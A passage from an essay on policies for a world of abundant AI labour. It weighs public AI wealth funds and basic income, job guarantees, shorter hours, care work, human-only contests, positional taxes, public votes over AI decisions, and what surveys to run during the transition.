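Self-government might also give people a purpose that is more than a game. They can take advice from machines, but if they hand over all the decisions, they are no longer governing themselves. According to Astral Codex Ten, Bostrom neglects politics as a source of meaning. Cowen expects people to insist on debating who should hold power even if AI could debate it better.

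But people who can still vote could lose their influence over decisions. Danaher warns that automation also makes the world harder to understand and people easier to manipulate. If the townspeople can't follow the AI's plans and get most of their information about those plans from the AI, they may vote for every proposal without really deciding anything.

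## What should planning for a world of abundant AI labour include?

Most plans for a world of abundant AI labour start with money, because governments already know how to collect it and pay it out. Governments have much less practice at helping people feel useful, and some critics think they shouldn't try.

### A share of what the machines earn

Once AI labour is abundant, few people could rely on wages for their share of what the economy produces. Wealth will mostly go to those who "own the robots", according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, so narrowing the wealth gap depends on spreading ownership. A government could tax profits from AI to pay everyone a basic income, put shares in a public fund and pay out the returns, or give citizens shares of their own.

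OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* suggests creating a national fund that would give all citizens a share in AI-driven growth, and shifting taxes towards capital. *A Piece of the Machine*, by the British member of parliament Liam Byrne (2026), calls for a National AI Dividend Fund.

Senator Bernie Sanders went further in June 2026, with a bill that would make the largest American AI companies hand over half their stock in a one-time tax. His office says the resulting fund would be worth about $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). A 5% annual payout would give each American just over $1,000. Tilo (2026) reports that most Americans support such a transfer of stock (*AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*). Lichtenberg (2026) reports that President Trump has also spoken warmly of making the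 public partners in AI (*MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). But Sanders told NPR that Sam Altman "was not enthusiastic" (*Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*).

An extra $1,000 is a 2% rise for someone on $50,000 a year, which adds less than 0.01 points of life satisfaction if *b* is 0.40. The fund would have to be almost fifty times larger to pay every American $50,000 a year. The main reason to start now is that people would own a stake before they needed to live on it. The bill leaves out everyone who isn't American. The same total shared among everyone in the world would come to a little over $40 each, which is also a rise of about 2% for someone on $2,000 a year.

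A full basic income would cost far more. Paying all 83 million people in Germany €1,200 a month, the amount used in the German trial, would cost about €1.2 trillion a year, more than a quarter of the country's current output. If AI made the economy eight times larger, the same payment would cost less than 4% of output. Many taxpayers would also get back roughly what they paid in. Recipients in the German trial worked slightly less, which cost the state about €90 a month per person in lost taxes and contributions, according to Economics for Inclusive Prosperity.

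Owning a share might also make it easier to live alongside more capable machines. In the experiments with the robot arm, people minded a faster robot less when its success raised their own expected earnings. But people can lose shares they are free to sell. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for state companies in the 1990s, many sold them cheaply to buyers who later became very rich. A public fund that pays dividends but never lets anyone sell their stake avoids this risk.

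Public ownership could also make governments reluctant to regulate. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a public stake as insurance against regulation. A government that pays its citizens out of AI profits would lose money, and perhaps votes, whenever it slowed the companies down. If one country taxes AI capital heavily, companies may build their next data centres in another. Even a perfect fund would deal only with poverty and the gap between owners and everyone else, and would not make anyone needed.

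### Guaranteed jobs and shorter hours

A job guarantee is meant to replace the latent functions of work as well as the pay. The best evidence for one in a rich country comes from Marienthal, where participants' wellbeing improved. The programme cost €7.4 million and raised spending per long-term unemployed person from €1,397 to €1,785 a month, according to the University of Oxford's *How job guarantee programmes can eliminate long-term unemployment*. After counting participants' taxes and the social enterprise's earnings, the net cost to the state was about €220 a month per participant. Kasy and Lehner found no sign that the guaranteed jobs displaced private ones. The European Commission has since set aside €23 million for similar pilots.

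These jobs were useful because Marienthal had gardens to tend and elderly residents who needed help, and nobody else was paying for enough of that work. After the transition, a robot could tend the gardens for almost nothing. To avoid turning into make-work, the guarantee would then have to rely on tasks that people want a human to do, such as keeping a lonely neighbour company.

Shorter hours would spread the remaining work more widely. OpenAI wants employers and unions to try a 32-hour week "with no loss in pay" and no loss of output, TechRadar's *OpenAI says AI could mean a 4-day week* reports. This would raise pay per hour by 25%, so most employers could afford it only if AI lets their staff do five days' work in four. Keynes's fifteen-hour week would go further. If AI took over 60% of the work in an office, all the staff could keep their jobs and work 16 hours a week instead of 40.

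The refugees in Bangladesh became less depressed once they had a job of less than eight hours a week, so even a little work may do a lot of good. But hours are hard to share between people with different skills. A hospital that still needs its surgeons cannot give half their operations to translators. And if promotion goes to whoever works longest, people will ignore a voluntary limit on hours, because those who keep to it will lose out to those who don't.

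### Care, teaching and local institutions

Stevenson, Imas and OpenAI all expect people to find more of their purpose in caring for and teaching each other. Stevenson wants these roles to be recognised, and OpenAI proposes funding them through more paid jobs in care, education and community services, and direct support for people who care for relatives. These proposals could help people both have status and be needed, provided people still want other humans to do this work.

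The supporting evidence is mostly correlational, like the Japanese finding about volunteering and *ikigai*. Collier also cites the life stories of thousands of elderly people, which the American government paid writers to record in the late 1930s. A 2025 analysis of the stories found that work featured as prominently as family and community as a source of meaning. In their work, people mostly valued their skills, a job well done and recognition from others, which they could get from coaching a football team as well as from an office job.

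Governments can pay carers, but they can't make people admire carers. Payment may even take away some of the satisfaction of helping, if a volunteer who visited a neighbour out of kindness starts to feel like a contractor. It seems safer to fund the building, the insurance and one organiser, and leave the visiting unpaid.

Local institutions can also become closed to outsiders. The upper-class women in Collier's example ran charity boards partly to keep their own circle in charge, and about a third of them disliked the work. A town that funds its choir and sports clubs could require them to admit newcomers and hold real elections. This would cost little, although members who enjoy being exclusive would resent it.

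### Contests and crafts for people only

Chess has stayed popular partly because tournaments ban computer help. Other contests, from poetry prizes to cookery competitions, could do the same. This would protect ways of gaining status, though it wouldn't make anyone needed. It would require little besides catching cheats, but that will take more effort as AI devices become smaller, and searching players' clothes for hidden electronics may make the contests less enjoyable.

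Crafts need reliable labels, because a machine-made bowl can look exactly like a handmade one. OpenAI's list includes systems for verifying where AI output came from. A label for human work would have to certify how someone made the bowl, so inspectors would have to visit workshops or watch recordings, which costs money and intrudes on makers' privacy. They would also need a rule for potters who shape the clay themselves but let AI draw the design.

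Honest labels help only if customers care whether a person made the work. In experiments, people would pay more for unique prints made by humans, but they offered hardly any more for stories written by humans. So labels may support some potters and painters but few novelists. They are still worth having because customers who do care are entitled to know what they are buying.

### Taxes on positional spending

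The comparison formula gives a rough idea of how high Robert Frank's tax on consumption should be. A person who gets ahead alone gains at the rate α + β, but if everyone spends more, each gains only at the rate α. A tax at rate *t* on extra spending, with the revenue shared out equally, brings the private gain into line with the shared one when:

(α + β)(1 − t) = α, so t = β / (α + β)

The right tax rate is therefore the share of income's effect that comes from comparison. If that share is between a sixth and a half, the tax should be between 17% and 50%. In the earlier example, where α and β were both 0.20, a worker gained 0.07 points from longer hours and lost 0.05 to tiredness. A 50% tax on the extra money would cut the gain to 0.04, so the worker would go home on time.

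Many people in rich countries already pay income tax at rates in this range, so governments may be doing much of this without intending to. After the transition, few people would work late to get ahead, but they would still bid against each other for houses with a sea view. A tax on those houses cannot reduce the number of views, so it would mainly lower what sellers receive, and the other 900 households in the town could share the revenue.

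Taxing every positional good would be much harder. Officials would have to decide whether someone bought a violin to play it or to show it off, and people could switch to competing over whatever remained untaxed. Where possible, a town might do better to share the scarce good, for example by keeping a public path along the cliff.

### A human say in collective decisions

Sanders's bill would give the public votes in AI companies as well as dividends. An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would use the public's shares to block harmful decisions. The president would nominate its seven members, subject to Senate approval, and they would cast the votes on behalf of the more than 300 million people receiving dividends. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* points out how much power this would give the members.

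OpenAI suggests giving workers formal input into how employers use AI, and creating representative ways for the public to take part in designing AI. Input gives workers less power than a share in the decision would, because a company can listen and still do what it had planned. In the imaginary town that an AI runs well, the residents would need the power to reject a plan and to replace the system. They would also need advice from an AI that the planners did not control.

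Little direct evidence shows how this would affect wellbeing. Kasy and Lehner cite research linking wellbeing to people's sense of autonomy, but controlling one's own life differs from having one vote among thousands. The argument rests mainly on people's right to govern themselves and on their need for protection if the machines' owners become less generous.

The drawback of leaving decisions to people is that they will sometimes choose badly. A town might vote against a flood barrier that it turns out to need. The town could reduce this risk by letting the AI decide technical matters within limits that residents set, but whoever decides what counts as technical would then have considerable power.

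### Changing people themselves

Instead of changing society, people could enhance their own abilities, perhaps by connecting their brains to computers, so that they could still make discoveries that machines had not. Danaher considers a merger of this kind and thinks it risky. It would make people needed again only if they could keep up with AI, and engineers can improve a data centre much faster than a brain. Enhancement could also become another arms race. Once half the children in a class had implants, the other parents would feel they had to agree to them, and the children would end up ranked as they were before.

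A drug or a brain implant might instead alter desires, removing the translator's wish to be useful or a person's envy of a richer neighbour. People already try to change what they want through meditation, religion and therapy, and few object. It would be cruel to forbid a safe pill that did the same for someone whose grief for a lost career would not lift.

But we could not tell from a satisfaction score whether the pill had solved the problem or hidden it. If being needed matters in itself, the translator would still have lost something that matters and would only have stopped minding. People who have been treated are also poor judges of whether the change was good, because a treatment that removes the wish to be useful also removes a reason to want that wish back. And a government could find it cheaper to make citizens content than to treat them well. At a minimum, adults should decide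 for themselves whether to take the pill, after a long waiting period and with a way to reverse its effects, and no benefit should depend on taking it. Nobody has any evidence about how such treatment would affect whole populations.

### A good end state after a bad transition

Even if people eventually live well, the decades before that could be miserable. Britain's early industrialisation is the usual example. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) compares output per worker with real wages and names the gap between them after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s.

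| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

By 1900, output per worker was 2.8 times its 1780 level and wages were 2.5 times theirs. Comparing only those two years hides how long workers waited for their share, since those who died in 1840 had seen very little of the gains.

In Allen's explanation, new technology made capital more valuable, and the share of national income that went to profits rose from about 20% to over 40%. The owners of capital invested much of their profits. Once the country had built enough machines and factories to use the new technology fully, wages began to rise with productivity.

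In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) disputes the size of the pause. In newer data, output per worker rose by only about 16% between 1770 and 1820, and real wages rose by 12%. Profits did take a larger share of income, but mostly at the expense of landowners. The population was also growing so fast that, based on earlier experience, wages should have fallen by about a quarter. Crafts concludes that the period is not an example of technology sharply reducing labour's share.

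That makes the pause a weak basis for predicting what AI will do to average wages. It is still a useful warning, because averages hide what happened to the workers whom machines replaced. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) reports that many of Manchester's hand-loom weavers worked 18-hour days for collapsing wages. It also explains that technology creates new tasks, such as designing and repairing machines, which eventually raised the demand for workers. After the transition, AI would do most of the new tasks too. Wages might then never catch up, and a pause would end only if governments or owners decided to share the gains.

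Governments can act before wages recover. Stevenson gives the example of Britain's Factory Act of 1833, which banned factory work for children under nine, limited the hours of older children and made them attend school. For AI, OpenAI proposes a safety net that automatically provides more cash and training once job losses pass a set threshold. Agreeing on the threshold in advance would help because displaced workers must pay rent the next month, and parliaments can take years to respond.

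The speed of the transition also matters. *Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) uses a theoretical model to compare economies that end up with the same amount of automation. In the model, when firms adopt AI faster, retraining schemes fill up and more workers permanently stop looking for jobs. But slower adoption delays cheaper medicine and higher incomes.

### Adults who lose a skill and children who never learn it

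Telephone operation was one of the most common jobs for young American women in the early twentieth century, and machines replaced most operators between 1920 and 1940. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) found that the next cohorts of young women were just as likely to have a job, because clerical and service work grew. But ten years later, the existing operators were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or no longer working.

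More recent technology seems to have had a similar effect. *Technological Transitions with Skill Heterogeneity Across Generations* reports that young workers changed occupations and retrained a good deal in response to innovations that favoured cognitive skills, while older workers hardly did. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar argue in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* that economies adjust slowly when new work needs very different skills, because the adjustment happens mainly as new generations enter the labour market.

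A 55-year-old translator needs different help from a five-year-old child. Retraining may be a poor offer if machines will soon overtake the new skill too, and a pension could do more good. Long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied when they retired, although their days hardly changed, so governments could let displaced workers over a certain age call themselves retired instead of unemployed. They could also pay some of them to teach their craft to anyone who wants to learn it for pleasure. These programmes would be needed only until this generation of displaced workers has grown old.

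Today's five-year-olds will probably not grieve for careers in translation, any more than most people now grieve for jobs as switchboard operators. But growing up later can also be a disadvantage. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) presents a model in which machines that are barely good enough to replace junior staff leave later generations poorer, because beginners lose the jobs in which they would have become experts. In the same model, much better machines make everyone richer. So children who start work halfway through the transition could fare worse than both their parents and their own children.

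Children born after the transition may never have a job in which others depend on them, a difficulty the operators' successors did not face. When American farms needed fewer hands, the country sent its teenagers to high school, which gave them new ways to earn respect and prepared them for other jobs. Schools after the transition would need a different purpose. They could give children real responsibilities, such as looking after younger pupils or deciding how to spend part of the school's budget, while some adults still remember being needed and can explain what was good about it.

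### The case against planning for meaning

Some of these proposals assume that governments know how people should live, and critics could reasonably call that paternalism. Kasy and Lehner give an economist's version of this objection. They argue that if people choose what is best for them, attaching conditions to a payment can only leave them worse off than giving them the same money unconditionally. On this view, people should be free to take a job or fish all day, as they prefer.

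This is a strong argument against making people work or volunteer for their income. But it doesn't mean governments should offer only money, because some good choices depend on other people. Nobody can create a choir or a shared weekend alone, and the refugees in Bangladesh valued a task that others had organised. A government can fund such opportunities without requiring anyone to take part.

Critics also doubt that anyone would mistake invented work for real work. Mrs Harper, one of the women in Collier's example, said of her volunteering that "a lot of it is busy work". A translator whose job is to check translations that are never wrong would notice quickly, and might feel more humiliated than if they had just been given the money. The best safeguard is to pay for a task only if someone outside the programme wants it done and would complain if it stopped.

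The most optimistic objection to planning is that people have always found new things to do. Farm workers' grandchildren became nurses and programmers, and chess became more popular after Deep Blue. Collier adds that changing material conditions change what people want. Planners in 1900 could not have predicted yoga classes or computer games, and today's planners might fund the wrong activities and crowd out better ones.

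But in most of these cases, people moved from one kind of needed work to another. The unemployed of Marienthal found little to replace their work, although they were also poor. Collier also quotes a bartender who lost his job in the pandemic and did not want "free money for no work", because he wanted to feel useful. Much of ordinary social life had also shut down at the time, so he might have felt differently if he could have seen friends. People will probably find new pursuits eventually. The stronger reason to plan is that this may take decades, as it did for American housewives, and those who adapt last will suffer most.

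### Choosing without agreeing on what matters

People who disagree about the good life can still agree on some policies. The table gives a judgement of how well each policy would do if satisfaction, being needed or self-government mattered most.

| Measure | Satisfaction | Being needed | Self-government | Easy to reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income or public fund | Helps | Little effect | Helps if citizens control it | Partly, since people come to rely on payments |
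| Voluntary guaranteed jobs | Helps some people a lot | Helps while the tasks are real | Little effect | Fairly easy |
| Shorter hours | Probably helps | Spreads the remaining work | Leaves time for politics | Yes |
| Open local institutions | Probably helps | Helps | Helps | Yes |
| Human-only contests and labels | Helps some people | Little effect | Little effect | Yes |
| Positional taxes | Helps a little | No effect | Limits the power of wealth | Yes |
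| Binding public votes | Uncertain | Helps a little | Essential | Easy to give up, hard to win back |
| Altered desires | Could help greatly | Could hide the loss | Dangerous | Perhaps not |

Open local institutions do well on all three views and cost little, so towns could start funding them now, even if AI progress stalled. Broad ownership does well on two views and matters for the third, because people can hire each other only if they have money. It is also urgent, since workers can't threaten to strike for a share once owners no longer need anyone's labour.

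Shorter working hours and human-only contests are good experiments because a town or a company can drop them if they fail. A mistake in giving machines the final say or in editing people's desires could remove the ability or the wish to correct it, so it makes sense to wait on both, even if that means losing some benefits for a while.

### What to measure from now on

National surveys should ask separately about satisfaction, daily mood and meaning, as Japan now does with *ikigai*. They should start before the transition, because a baseline can't be collected afterwards. That baseline is missing for housewives and Go players.

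Surveys should also ask people whether anything important would go undone if they stopped doing what they do, whether they compare themselves with machines, whom they turn to for company, and whether they feel able to change decisions that affect their town. Few surveys ask these questions. The same people should answer every year, so that researchers can tell a translator who has adapted from one who has dropped out of the survey.

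Results by year of birth would show whether discontent is mainly found in the generation that lost its work or persists among children who never expected to work. A government that plans to introduce a dividend or a four-day week nationwide could also learn more from the programme by choosing at random which towns start first. Everyone in a town would then get the money or the free time at once, which is closer to abundance than paying a hundred people whose neighbours get nothing.
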